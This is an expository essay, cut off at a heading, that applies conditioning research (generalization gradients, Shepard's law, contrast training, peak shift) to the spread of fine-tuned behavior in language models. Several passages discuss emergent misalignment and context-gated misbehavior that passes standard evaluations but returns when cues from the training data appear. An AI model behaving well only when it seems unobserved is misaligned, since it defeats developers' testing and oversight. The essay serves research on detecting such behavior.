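# Stimulus generalization, discrimination learning and renewal as a guide to when trained networks confine or spread a behavior

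## The question and the basic terms of conditioning

Stimulus generalization is the tendency of an animal or person that has learned to respond to one stimulus to respond the same way to similar ones. Psychologists have studied it since Pavlov's work with dogs, along with two related findings: training with contrasting stimuli narrows the response, and a response that has died away in one setting often returns in another. Since early 2025, researchers who train language models have run into a similar problem. They teach a model a narrow habit and then find it in situations where nobody taught it, or they find that the habit is absent in their tests but still appears elsewhere.

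In a classic animal experiment, described in the textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization*, Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking in the presence of one color and then showed them other colors. The birds pecked at those too, most at the trained color and less as the colors grew more different from it. Psychologists call the curve of response strength against distance from the trained stimulus a generalization gradient. In the language-model case, OpenAI fine-tuned models (gave already trained models some further training) on incorrect answers in one subject area, then asked them open-ended questions. A second model judged what percentage of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or otherwise contrary to what the developers intended. Training on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects produced misbehavior well outside that subject, while training on correct answers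 did not. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior emergent misalignment.

Soligo (2025) asks why training favors general misbehavior over just learning the task in the data, such as writing bad code. Yet training can also produce misbehavior that looks confined. *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) examines three popular remedies for the spread of misbehavior and finds that each can leave a model that appears well behaved under standard evaluations but reverts to broad misbehavior when a prompt contains cues from the bad training data. Such a model has a context-gated disposition, a learned tendency that appears only when certain contextual cues are present.

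After training in one context, what decides whether a behavior appears everywhere or only in that context? A developer can test a model in only so many contexts, and a test without the right cue will miss a behavior that depends on that cue. There is no general answer yet for language models. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* collects several cases of narrow training with broad effects, but it offers no theory of which data will have them and suggests that one may be hard to find. The psychology of learning does have theories of the equivalent question in animals, some precise enough to write as equations. Whether they apply to language models depends on which features of animal learning and model training one treats as equivalent.

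### Terms from the animal laboratory

In Pavlovian (or classical) conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. For example, a dog that repeatedly hears a tone before getting food comes to salivate at the tone. In the standard vocabulary, which Mondragón, Gray and colleagues (2014) give in *SSCC TD*, the tone is the conditioned stimulus, the food is the unconditioned stimulus or reinforcer, and the salivation is the conditioned response. We can call the first two the cue and the outcome. In instrumental (or operant) conditioning, consequences shape what the animal does. For example, a rat that gets food when it presses a bar presses more often. The rat has to act to get the food, whereas Pavlov's dog gets it whatever it does. Rothschild (2026) says in *The New Associationism* that the two kinds of conditioning are not entirely separate, because an animal working for food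 also has to learn how its surroundings behave. In either procedure, reinforcement means supplying the outcome that strengthens the response.

In contrast training, which psychologists call discrimination training, an experimenter reinforces the response with one stimulus, the S+, and withholds reinforcement with another, the S−. Pavlov gave a dog food after a luminous circle and no food after a luminous square. Mondragón and colleagues use this case to explain why generalization happens. Suppose the circle consists of A, which only the circle has, and X, which it shares with the square. The square then consists of B and X. When the dog is fed after the circle, it learns to associate both A and X with food. Because the square also contains X, the dog salivates when the square appears. X is a shared feature, a part of the input that is present both in the training situation and in others.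 A is a distinctive feature, present only in training. Much of the question about trained networks is which of these two features ends up controlling the behavior.

Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the outcome that supported it stops. When the food stops, the rat keeps pressing the bar for a while and then presses less and less. The response declines because the rat presses without getting food, and the passage of time alone does not have the same effect. The decline does not prove that the animal has lost what it learned. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) lists several ways an extinguished behavior can relapse. One is renewal, in which the behavior returns when the context differs from the one where it was extinguished.

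Context means the background in which a cue appears. For the rats in *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, it is a training chamber with its own combination of sights and textures. Context can also include less obvious things, such as how an animal gets to the session. *Attention & Categorization* describes work by Welker and McAuley in which rats whose food was removed stopped pressing a bar sooner if the experimenters also changed the surroundings or just the way the rats were brought to the session. Context and cue are not sharply distinct. In the model that Mondragón and colleagues propose, the context can combine with a cue to form a compound, which gains and loses strength like any other stimulus.

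### How a network learns

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. Gradient descent then changes all the weights slightly, in the direction that most reduces the loss. The update replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes all the slopes together. Repeating this update many times turns a network that can do nothing useful into one that can write prose and computer code.

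Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model with a smaller set of examples, such as requests for medical advice, each paired with a bad answer. The loss measures error only on those examples, not on questions about history or requests for poems. But the weights that produce the medical answers also produce the poems, so training on the medical examples can change the poems too, and the procedure sets no explicit limit on how far the change generalizes.

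In most deployed models the weights then stay fixed. A model can still pick up a pattern from the text of a prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning, but the effect is limited to that text. Rothschild insists on distinguishing slow training from fast use, which matters here because some comparisons with animal learning concern training and others concern only use.

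### What corresponds to what

The table sets the terms side by side. A system prompt, listed in the row for context, is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message.

| Conditioning | Language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The prompt, or the part of it that sets the task | Wavelength orders colors by distance; prompts have no such ready-made scale |
| Response | The text the model writes | A peck is one act; an answer can be bad in many ways |
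| Reinforcement | The training target, or a reward score | Food follows something the animal did; a target spells out what to do |
| S+ | Training prompts paired with the bad answer | An S+ is usually one stimulus repeated; training prompts vary |
| S− | Training prompts paired with a good answer | The animal gets nothing; the model gets another answer to copy |
| Extinction | Later fine-tuning on good answers | Withholding food teaches an animal; withholding a target changes no weights |
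| Context | System prompt, task format and other surrounding text | A chamber is physically separate from the tone; here both are text |
| Test | New prompts, with the weights fixed | Unrewarded tests teach the animal something; test prompts leave the weights alone |

The row for reinforcement is the most open to objection. Rothschild quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct output, "is not something that happens in nature." Taken literally, that seems right. Rothschild concedes the point but cites evidence that brains learn from errors in their own predictions, with the next moment of experience serving as the correct output. Models can also be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a score makes them more or less likely in future. This is much closer to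 how a rat is conditioned. OpenAI saw emergent misalignment with this kind of training too, so misbehavior can spread even when the model isn't given the answers.

Extinction fits language model training less well. An animal that expects food learns from its absence, but a language model needs an alternative answer to train on, so the procedure is more like teaching a competing response than letting an old one lapse. Networks are easier to test without further learning, because a researcher can run thousands of prompts without changing the weights. Experimenters usually measure a pigeon's generalization gradient without rewarding the bird, and *Attention & Categorization* warns that it may be learning during the test that the new stimuli bring no food.

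### Three strengths of claim

People who compare animals with networks may be claiming that the same equation governs both, that both behave alike under the same experimental design, or that one loosely resembles the other.

The strongest claim is that conditioning and network training follow the same equation, and in a few places it is true. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, the best-known theory of Pavlovian learning, gives the change in a cue's strength on each trial as ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV). Here λ is the strength the outcome will support, ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, and α and β set the speed of learning. The term in brackets is a prediction error. If a network has a single layer of weights, its prediction is ΣV, and its loss is half the squared error, ½(λ − ΣV)², then gradient descent changes each weight in use by a fraction of λ − ΣV, which is the same formula. Rescorla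 noticed this, and in a 1988 passage that Rothschild quotes, he called the network rule "virtually identical" to the model. The formula does not fully describe a network with many layers, because training also changes the lower layers, and with them the features that serve as cues.

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, finds the Rescorla–Wagner equation in a variant of attention, the component of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. This variant, called DeltaNet, keeps a running memory that updates by exactly the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Qiao limits the result to the fast memory a model forms while reading a prompt. It does not cover the slow learning of weights, so it does not apply to fine-tuning. Standard softmax attention has no exact counterpart among the models of animal learning.

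The middle claim needs no common equation. To test it, one runs the design of an animal experiment on a network and checks whether the result is the same. A network that learns a response in one context, unlearns it in a second and produces it again when returned to the first shows renewal, whatever goes on inside it. Qiao separates this kind of claim from the first by labeling each statement as derived from the algebra or measured, and counts only measurements on trained models as evidence about trained networks. Matching behavior leaves the cause open, even in animal experiments, where *Attention & Categorization* concludes that graded responding sometimes reflects innate factors and sometimes experience. But this kind of claim matters most for predicting where a trained behavior will appear.

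Loose resemblances between language models and conditioned animals are easy to find but not very useful. Roitblat, in *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, calls language models "stimulus-response machines" because they map a context to a token. That description fits almost any device with an input and an output, so it can't be used to predict whether a model trained to give bad medical advice will also give bad advice on other subjects.

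### Who has drawn the comparison

Rothschild and Qiao draw the comparison openly, Rothschild for deep learning as a whole and Qiao for linear attention, the family that includes DeltaNet. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) applies both forms of conditioning to navigating agents, combining quick reactions to cues with more flexible learning about actions. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) instead uses models to study people. It repeatedly presents pairs of tokens in the prompts of six open models to decide between theories of how associating two things changes the way people represent them. None of these works studies misbehavior.

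Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) study it in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*. They gave models questions with a mix of relevant and inappropriate passages, such as fake news or hate speech. One piece of fake news among twenty accurate passages cut the response quality of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by 23%, and each further bad passage did less damage than the last. They explain this pattern with an adapted Rescorla–Wagner rule in which V is the probability that the model bases its answer on a given type of passage.

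The adaptation is weaker than it looks. Its equation includes a coefficient γ for competition between cues, which the original theory sets to one. If the probabilities sum to one, as the paper assumes, the predicted change is αβ(1 − γ)(1 − V), although the paper prints 1 − γ as a divisor. The change is therefore zero at the original value of γ. With a smaller γ, the equation describes only diminishing returns, which many processes show. In a follow-up from much the same group, *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the comparison a conceptual analogy and acknowledge that the weights do not change while a model reads its prompt. Both papers belong in the category of loose resemblance, and both concern the effects of a prompt rather than the lasting effects of training.

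No published study appears to use generalization gradients, contrast training or renewal to explain why fine-tuned misbehavior spreads in one case and appears only with a cue in another. The closest work is a December 2025 post, *Alignment Fine-Tuning: Lessons from Operant Conditioning*, which offers advice to people who train models. It is by a neuroscientist who trains mice and rats and writes as foodforthought.

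Some existing explanations come close to conditioning theory without using its terms. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) appeals to similarity between the model's internal representations, and it objects to explanations that treat the model as a person with a malicious character. In *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Maxime Riché and nielsrolf argue that a constant pattern in the training data, such as a fixed system prompt, can lead a model to learn a behavior conditional on that pattern. In conditioning terms, the context has gained control of the response. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on models fine-tuned to write insecure code, Evans (2025) suggests that misbehavior spreads because training rewards malice in the code examples (an S+) and applies no offsetting pressure anywhere else (no S−).

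## How far a learned response spreads to new stimuli

A newly conditioned dog responds to many stimuli that its trainer never used. Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, called this early stage the "period of generalization." Once a tone of 1,000 vibrations per second could make a dog salivate, many other tones could too, though tones further from the original had less effect. Likewise, after training on one patch of skin, touches elsewhere on the body produced a response that weakened with distance from that patch. Pavlov thought this was useful to the animal because natural signals vary. A predator's call changes with its distance and the tension of its vocal cords, so prey that fled only from the exact call it had heard before would often fail to flee.

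How far the response spread also depended on timing. When the cue overlapped with the outcome, the response spread only within one sense and only for a while, but when a pause of one to three minutes separated them, it spread to every sense and the spread lasted. In one series, a colleague named Grossman touched a dog's skin and, a minute after the touch had ended, gave it acid, which makes dogs salivate. The dog then also salivated the first time it was exposed to a cold stimulus and the first time it heard a musical tone, mostly after the stimulus had stopped, as it did with the touch. Pavlov argued that these new stimuli were not simply reviving an older reaction to the experimental room. Dogs at first salivate to the whole room, and a surprise can revive that reaction after it has faded (Pavlov once revived it by walking in to watch). But the spread across senses also occurred in dogs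 whose reaction to the room had faded long before, and a revived reaction would have come at once instead of after the trained delay.

These dogs are unlikely to have mistaken a musical tone for a touch on the skin, so resemblance can't be the only factor in how far a response spreads, although most later research is about resemblance.

### Guttman and Kalish's pigeons

Pavlov described the decline in general terms, and Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured it in 1956 in the pigeon experiment mentioned earlier. They trained four groups of birds to peck a key lit from behind by a single wavelength of light, either 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometers, a range that runs from green to orange. Food came on a variable-interval schedule, meaning that a peck earned food only after an unpredictable wait. Birds trained this way keep pecking long after the food stops, so Guttman and Kalish could test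 them without food. They showed each bird the trained color and a range of others repeatedly in random order. The birds pecked enough at each wavelength for the experimenters to draw a separate gradient for every bird.

In *Experiments in Discrimination*, an article for general readers, Guttman (1958) wrote that the rate of pecking declined in proportion to the difference in wavelength.

Guttman and Kalish also tested whether animals generalize only because they can't quite tell the new stimulus from the old one. If so, gradients would be steep in the parts of the spectrum where pigeons distinguish neighboring wavelengths well, and shallow where they distinguish them badly. But the slopes were much the same wherever the trained color lay, and did not match existing measurements of how finely pigeons discriminate colors.

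In 1981, Werner Honig and Peter Urcuioli reviewed the next twenty-five years of research. According to the summary in Behaviorist Book Club's *The legacy of Guttman and Kalish (1956)*, researchers had refined the testing procedures and found that attention, inhibitory control (learning to withhold a response) and discriminability, among other things, influence the shape of gradients. The 1956 study may have missed the influence of discriminability because it compared gradients from one laboratory with discrimination measurements from another, and an error in either could hide a real relationship. A weaker version of its conclusion still holds. Perception limits how steep a gradient can be, because an animal can't respond differently to two colors that look identical to it, but a gradient can be much flatter than that limit. Jenkins and Harrison used tones to raise a separate question, whether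 a pigeon would show any gradient without some experience of contrasting stimuli.

### Shepard's law

Pavlov and Guttman both described a learned response as weakening in proportion to a new stimulus's physical distance from the trained one, which taken literally is a straight line. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard argued that the decline instead follows a curve, which is nearly the same in every species and sense when distance is measured properly.

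Physical units are a poor measure of how different stimuli seem, because equal steps in wavelength need not look equal. Shepard worked backward from behavior, using multidimensional scaling. The experimenter records how often people or animals confuse each pair of stimuli, or how similar people judge them to be. A computer then places the stimuli as points on a map so that pairs confused more often or judged more similar lie closer together. The procedure assumes that similarity falls with distance but not what form the fall takes, so the form can be estimated from the data. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) report in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* that Shepard found the same relationship for geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals, and colors as seen by both people and pigeons.

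The law is g(d) = exp(−kd), where g is the response to a new stimulus as a fraction of the response to the trained one, d is the psychological distance between them, and k sets how quickly the response declines. With k = 1, the response falls to 61% of its full strength at a distance of 0.5, 37% at 1, and 14% at 2. The curve drops fastest right beside the trained stimulus and has a long tail that never reaches zero.

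Shepard derived this curve from what a sensible learner should do. Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. Berries of that kind are all poisonous and occupy some region in the space of possible berries, but the bird doesn't know where the region ends. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan express the bird's problem as the conditional probability that the region contains a second berry, given that it contains the first.

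In one dimension the calculation is short. Let the region be an interval of length s that could lie anywhere so long as it covers the first berry. The chance that it also covers a berry at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. A bird that knew s would therefore have a straight-line gradient. A bird that doesn't know s has to average over all the possible lengths. Let the prior probability of a length s be proportional to exp(−s/μ), where μ is the average length. This is the maximum-entropy choice, which assumes nothing beyond the average. Longer intervals are more likely to cover the first berry in the first place, so after that berry the weight on each length is s·exp(−s/μ)/μ². The average is then

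g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/s) · s·exp(−s/μ)/μ² ds = exp(−d/μ),

with the integral running from d to infinity. This is Shepard's law with k = 1/μ. A bird that expects kinds to be broad will avoid berries quite unlike the one that made it ill, and a bird that expects them to be narrow will not. Shepard and Kannappan add that the choice of prior matters remarkably little: any reasonable one gives a curve close to an exponential, and the maximum-entropy prior gives it exactly.

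The most important assumption is that things with the same consequence sit together on the map. Shepard (2001), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, defends it for biological kinds, arguing that edible, poisonous or predatory things of one basic kind generally form a connected region, despite differences in size, shape and color. The assumption doesn't hold for every set of stimuli an experimenter might choose. Shepard and Kannappan simulated a small network that had to respond to five of twenty stimuli, and it learned more slowly when the five were scattered among the others than when they were side by side.

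A few varied examples should widen the bird's generalization gradient, and many similar ones should narrow it. If two poisonous berries are far apart on the map, the region must be large enough to hold both, so the bird should avoid everything between them and a good deal beyond. If it meets many poisonous berries close together, a small region becomes more plausible, provided they are a random sample of the poisonous kind. Four berries within two units of each other are 5⁴, or 625, times as probable if they come from a region two units wide as from one ten units wide.

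Emergent misalignment looks like the opposite, since a model fine-tuned on many examples from one subject misbehaves in others. The model may not be this kind of learner, or the examples may not be close together in the space that matters. Bad answers about medicine share a subject, but they are also all bad, and a region of "bad answers" covers every subject. The law alone doesn't determine which space is the right one.

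Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, notes that exceptions to Shepard's exponential curve often follow a Gaussian, which has a rounded top instead of a sharp peak. One likely cause is that observers can't tell very similar stimuli apart and so respond equally to them.

A more basic objection to the map is that the distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A, but people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Blough, in *Theoretical Approaches*, takes this example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who proposed in 1977 to compare lists of features instead of distances. In Tversky's model, shared features add to the similarity of two things and unshared features subtract from it, with more subtracted for those of the thing in focus. Suppose two objects share four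 features, the first has two of its own and the second has six. If each shared feature adds 1, and each unshared feature subtracts 0.5 when it belongs to the object in focus and 0.1 otherwise, the similarity of the first to the second is 4 − 1 − 0.6 = 2.4, and that of the second to the first is 4 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.8. Blough found a similar asymmetry in pigeons searching for letters on a screen. With some pairs of letters, the birds did distinctly better when one was the target than when the other was. So even if we know how readily a response spreads from one situation to another, we may not know how readily it would spread back.

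### Similarity that is not physical

Stimuli that look alike to an experimenter may not look alike to the subject. White flowers that people can hardly tell apart may look quite different to bees, because the flowers reflect different amounts of ultraviolet light. Experience also affects how similar stimuli seem. Blough, in *The Perception of Similarity*, notes that the sounds of L and R are quite distinct to native English speakers but extremely similar to native Japanese speakers. Shepard and Kannappan reproduced an effect of this sort in their network. They trained it on ten responses in succession, always rewarding the same five stimuli, and then trained an eleventh response on just one of those five. The new response dropped off more sharply than usual at the edges of the old group, because the earlier training had changed the lower layer of weights and therefore the distances between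 stimuli.

People's knowledge of categories also shapes the map. Marjieh and colleagues showed 773 people pairs of animal photographs and told them that one animal in each pair had a fictitious enzyme. Participants rated how likely the other animal was to have it too. Other participants did the same with fruits or vegetables. In total, 2,406 people made 390,819 judgments, on 120 pictures of each type. In the map made from these judgments, the animals formed groups such as herbivores, carnivores, reptiles, amphibians and birds. Vegetables separated partly by whether they grow above or below the ground, which a photograph may not show. The exponential law held on these maps as it had for simple tones and colors.

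This is good evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence that the results could have been predicted in advance, because the distances came from the same judgments they were then used to organize. A separate group rated how similar the pictures were, with no mention of enzymes, and their ratings correlated with the enzyme judgments at .71 for animals, .55 for fruits and .36 for vegetables. Similarity therefore accounted for about half of the variation in the enzyme judgments for animals and only 13% for vegetables. Some of the shortfall is noise, since each pair had only about nine ratings, but it still suggests that judging how alike two things are is different from judging whether a property of one carries over to the other. Using Shepard's law to predict where a fine-tuned behavior will appear likewise requires a measure of distance between prompts that doesn't depend on having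 already seen the behavior.

A response can also spread between stimuli that don't resemble each other, if a person has learned to connect them. *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* (Eilifsen and Arntzen, 2021) describes experiments that Walter Shipley published in 1935. Shipley sounded a buzzer or flashed a light and then tapped male students on the cheek with a small metal rod, until both the buzzer and the light made them wink. Next, he paired the light alone with a mild shock to the finger, so that the students pulled the finger away when they saw the light. When the buzzer sounded again, six of the ten students pulled their finger away, although Shipley had never paired the buzzer with a shock.

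Shipley first thought that the buzzer and the light had become linked because both led to a wink. But in a comparison group, only the buzzer was paired with the tap and only the light with the shock, and seven of ten students still withdrew their finger when the buzzer sounded. Few students in the other control groups did so, which is evidence against the idea that a person who has had a shock will flinch at anything. Shipley concluded that the shock itself had caused a slight wink, which then became a signal for withdrawing the finger. Nobody had observed these winks. A later replication reported them, but only a short abstract of it remains.

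From the 1950s, researchers mostly studied the effect with words and nonsense syllables. In a typical study, Bugelski and Scharlock had twenty students learn to answer each syllable on list A with one from list B, then each syllable on list B with one from list C, and finally each syllable on list A with one from list C. People in such studies usually learned the final pairs faster than a control group with no indirect link between them. Eilifsen and Arntzen note that such links, like those between words and things, are arbitrary, based on convention and not on physical likeness. A map of how similar stimuli look or sound would therefore not show them.

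People can also change the basis for their responses during an experiment. Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, taught people to sort two very similar colors into two categories, then tested them on a wider range of hues. At first their answers followed a gradient with a peak, as animals' responses do after such training. As the test went on, the peak disappeared and the answers rose along the range, although the experimenters had taught them nothing about the new hues. People would respond this way if they had arrived at a rule such as "the bluer it is, the more surely it belongs here."

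### Why people's gradients differ

*Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* (Yu, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2023) shows that a flat average gradient can mislead psychologists, who usually average the gradients of all their participants and take a flat result as a sign that people generalize broadly. The paper reanalyzes two experiments, each with forty people, in which circles of certain sizes came before a painful electric shock. On every trial, participants estimated the circle's size and rated how strongly they expected a shock.

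Their model multiplies v, the strength of the link between circle and shock, by the similarity of a new circle to the trained one. v grows according to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and similarity follows Shepard's law, exp(−λd), with a separate λ for each person. If a new circle has a similarity of 0.5, someone with v = 0.9 has an expectation of shock that falls from 0.9 for the trained circle to 0.45 for the new one. For someone with v = 0.2, it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so the gradient looks almost flat even though both people generalize to the same degree.

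Yu and colleagues defined an overgeneralizer as someone who had learned the link and kept at least 70% of the response for the circle least like the trained one, which differed from it in size by 68.62 mm. This means λ is at most 0.0052, since exp(−0.0052 × 68.62) is 0.70. They sorted the other learners by whether their response fell with the actual difference in size or with the difference they reported seeing.

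| Classification | Experiment 1: one training circle, followed by a shock half the time | Experiment 2: one circle followed by a shock 83% of the time, another never |
|---|---|---|
| Learned no link between circle and shock | 14 people | 4 people |
| Overgeneralized | 2 | 3 |
| Response followed real size | 11 | 11 |
| Response followed perceived size | 5 | 18 |
| Unclear | 8 | 4 |

Only five of the eighty people fit the usual interpretation of a flat gradient. In the first experiment, far more people had flat gradients because they had learned nothing that could generalize. People who followed perceived size had broader gradients than those who followed real size, but only because their estimates varied more.

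The numbers are small, and the experiments differed in both the frequency of shocks and the presence of a safe circle, so either could explain the improvement in learning. Yu and colleagues had not expected so many more people to follow perceived size in the second experiment, and suggest that the increase may be due to chance in sampling. They modeled only the participants' stated expectations of a shock, because they had too few measurements of the startle reflex to model it. They cite other work in which differences in memory, as well as perception, helped explain why gradients vary from person to person.

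### Failing to notice a difference, or ignoring it

An animal may respond to a new stimulus because it doesn't notice the change or because it notices but treats the change as irrelevant, and the generalization gradient can look the same in both cases.

People sometimes generalize a learned response because they fail to tell a new stimulus from the trained one. In several studies that Yu and colleagues review, people responded strongly to a new stimulus when they mistook it for the trained one, and weakly to the trained one when they mistook it for something else. After researchers corrected for these mistakes, the generalization gradients became much narrower.

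Pavlov's dogs are an example of the other case. After a dog had firmly learned to salivate to one tone, the experimenters tried a neighboring tone, and the dog often salivated much less. As they repeated the neighboring tone without food, the dog salivated more and more until the two tones had equal effects. The response to the neighboring tone fell away for good only after further repetition. Pavlov explained the weak first response as interference from an "investigatory reflex," the turning of the head and ears toward something new. If that is right, the dog heard the difference from the start but, once the novelty wore off, responded for a time as if the difference did not matter. An experimenter who measured only during that period would have found a flat gradient and might have concluded that the dog could not tell the tones apart.

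Blough makes a similar point about pigeons that get food with one random set of photographs and not with another. The birds may come to respond equally to every photograph in the rewarded set, but presumably they do not all look alike to the birds.

Telling these cases apart takes a second measurement alongside the response, such as the size estimates in Yu and colleagues' experiments or the movement of a dog's ears. This is easy to get with language models. If a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice starts to give bad legal advice, a researcher can ask it to sort questions into medical and legal ones. It can almost certainly still do so, and if it does, a failure to register the change of subject did not cause the misbehavior to spread. The remedy depends on which case applies, because training cannot make an animal respond to a difference that its senses do not register. If the animal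 registers the difference but ignores it, an experimenter can give it a reason to respond, for example by feeding it after one tone and never after the other.

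## How training with contrasting stimuli narrows a response

In 1960, Jenkins and Harrison used pigeons to separate the effect of training with one stimulus from that of training with a contrast. All the birds got food for pecking a key while a tone of 1,000 Hz (cycles per second) played, but the groups differed in what else they heard, as *Attention & Categorization* describes.

For one group, the tone played whenever the lights were on and the birds could peck. A second group could also peck in silence but got no food for it. A third could also peck during a tone of 950 Hz, less than a semitone lower, and got no food for that either. The experimenters then tested the birds with tones from 300 to 3,500 Hz, a range of about three and a half octaves.

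The birds that had always heard the tone pecked equally at every pitch, so their generalization gradient was flat. After training with tone and silence, the gradient peaked at the trained pitch. After training with two neighboring tones, the peak was much narrower.

The flat gradient makes sense if animals learn about what predicts food. When the tone was always on, it accompanied both the pecks that earned food and those that earned nothing, so a bird lost nothing by ignoring it. The birds trained with silence as a contrast had to notice whether a tone was playing but not its pitch, since pecking at any sound would have worked just as well. Yet these birds responded less to other pitches, even though no other pitch had ever gone unrewarded. Perhaps the contrast with silence made them attend to the tone, and their responding then weakened as the pitch moved away from the trained one, as in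 ordinary generalization.

### Whether a gradient needs contrast

The experiment bears on an older dispute. Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence held that spread is a basic property of learning. In their view, when an animal learns to respond to one stimulus, similar stimuli automatically gain some power to evoke the response, and the most similar gain the most. Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade rejected this idea in 1946. According to *Generalization and Decision Theory* (Collins, 1974), they argued that an animal responds to a new stimulus because it fails to discriminate it from the old one, and that no gradient will appear without some explicit or implicit contrast training.

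Lashley and Wade predicted the flat gradient. But Guttman and Kalish's pigeons also trained with just one stimulus, and their gradients had clear peaks. One possible explanation for the difference is that the pigeons had contrast training with colors before they reached the laboratory. A bird that picks out food by its color learns that some colors go with food and others don't, but it may have had no comparable experience with pure tones.

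Peterson tested this by raising ducklings in light of a single wavelength, 589 nanometers, so that they never saw one color contrasted with another. Their gradients were fairly flat, while those of ducklings raised in ordinary light were steep. This seemed to strongly support Lashley and Wade, but later experiments didn't confirm it. Riley and Leuin also raised birds in light of 589 nanometers and, ten days after hatching, trained them to peck a disk of that color. A week later, the birds pecked more at a disk of 569 nanometers than at one of 550, although both colors were new to them. Many similar experiments gave the same result, including some in which the birds wore filtering contact lenses.

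*Attention & Categorization* suggests that Peterson's results conflict less with Riley and Leuin's than they seem to. Peterson tested a much wider range of colors, and those data may include a small decline at the wavelengths Riley and Leuin used. If so, experience with colors steepens a gradient that exists without it. Sounds seem to work differently. Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel raised animals with only one sound and found flat gradients when they tested them with other sounds.

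Neither side was right in general, since birds seem to already have a gradient for color but need a contrast before one appears for pitch. The strict form of Lashley and Wade's claim is also hard to test because it allows for implicit contrast. For example, a pigeon that has seen only one color on the key has probably also pecked the wall beside it without getting food.

Evans suggests that misbehavior spreads because training includes no S−. If so, a fine-tuned language model is in much the same position as the pigeons that always heard the tone. But Guttman and Kalish's birds had no explicit contrast either, and they still responded less to other colors. The lack of an S− therefore allows broad spread but doesn't guarantee it, and the outcome also depends on what the learner was like before training.

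### All-or-none responses

Lashley and Wade's idea that an animal either takes a new stimulus for the trained one or doesn't has survived in another form. Collins describes an experiment by Migler in which rats heard clicks at one of two speeds. After fast clicks, a rat could press a key at once for a reward, but after slow clicks it had to wait at least six seconds. When Migler played clicks at speeds in between, nearly all the waits were either one to two seconds or six to seven. The rats were still giving one learned response or the other. Only the mixture changed, which put the average wait in between and made it look like a smooth gradient.

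Collins found much the same with pigeons pecking at colored keys. As the color moved away from the S+, the birds spent less time pecking in the trained pattern, but when they did, they pecked at almost the same speed. Contrast training can therefore narrow a response by making it rarer without weakening it. This matters for testing language models because, if 5% of a model's answers to some kind of question are misaligned, those answers may be as bad as the ones it learned in training, and a small sample could easily miss them.

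### Spence's subtraction

In 1937, Spence proposed an explanation of how contrast changes a gradient. He assumed that reward after the S+ produces excitation, a tendency to respond, and that non-reward after the S− produces inhibition, a tendency to hold back. In his account, both spread to similar stimuli, and the strength of the response to any stimulus is its excitation minus its inhibition.

*Attention & Categorization* gives an invented example in which a rat licks for water when it sees a display of circles. Five circles are the S+ and six are the S−. The example's numbers are licks per ten minutes above or below the rat's normal rate.

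| Circles shown | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (S+) | 6 (S−) | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation | 5 | 15 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Inhibition | 0 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| Difference | 5 | 10 | 25 | 10 | −10 | −25 | −10 |

The rat should now respond most to four circles, a display it never saw in training. Five circles produce more excitation, but they are so close to the S− that they also produce a lot of inhibition. Psychologists use the term "peak shift" for this movement of the strongest response away from the S−.

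The size of the shift depends on the distance between the S+ and the S−. Suppose the gradients keep their shapes. If the S− is seven circles instead of six, the responses to four and five circles are both 35. If the S− is eight circles, the peak is back at five, with a response of 45.

Subtraction can also explain a result that seemed to show that animals grasp relationships. Wolfgang Köhler taught birds and chimpanzees to choose the brighter of two lights, then offered them that light alongside one brighter still. They chose the new one, and Köhler concluded that they had learned "brighter" rather than a particular brightness. In the table, a rat trained to prefer five circles to six would likewise prefer four to five, without any idea of "fewer." The two explanations predict different choices between three circles and four. A rat following the rule "fewer" would choose three, but the subtraction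 predicts that it would choose four, because it gives four circles 25 licks and three only 10.

Hanson's 1959 experiments with pigeons produced the predicted shift. The S+ was a light of 550 nanometers, and different groups had an S− of 555, 560, 570 or 590. According to Livesey and McLaren, birds with an S− of 560 strongly preferred 540 to the 550 that had earned them food. Their pecking fell sharply at 530 and below, as subtraction would predict but a rule such as "the greener the better" would not. The closer the S− was to the S+, the further the gradient moved away from the S+, which Spence's account also implies.

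Peak shift also occurs in birds with no earlier experience of different colors. In a 1975 experiment by Terrace, whose abstract Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, ducklings raised in light of 589 nanometers showed peak shift after learning to respond to that color and not to one of either 570 or 610 nanometers. Chicks raised in the same kind of light have responded most to colors they had never seen before the test. This would be hard to explain if birds learned the order of colors only through experience.

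### Where subtraction falls short

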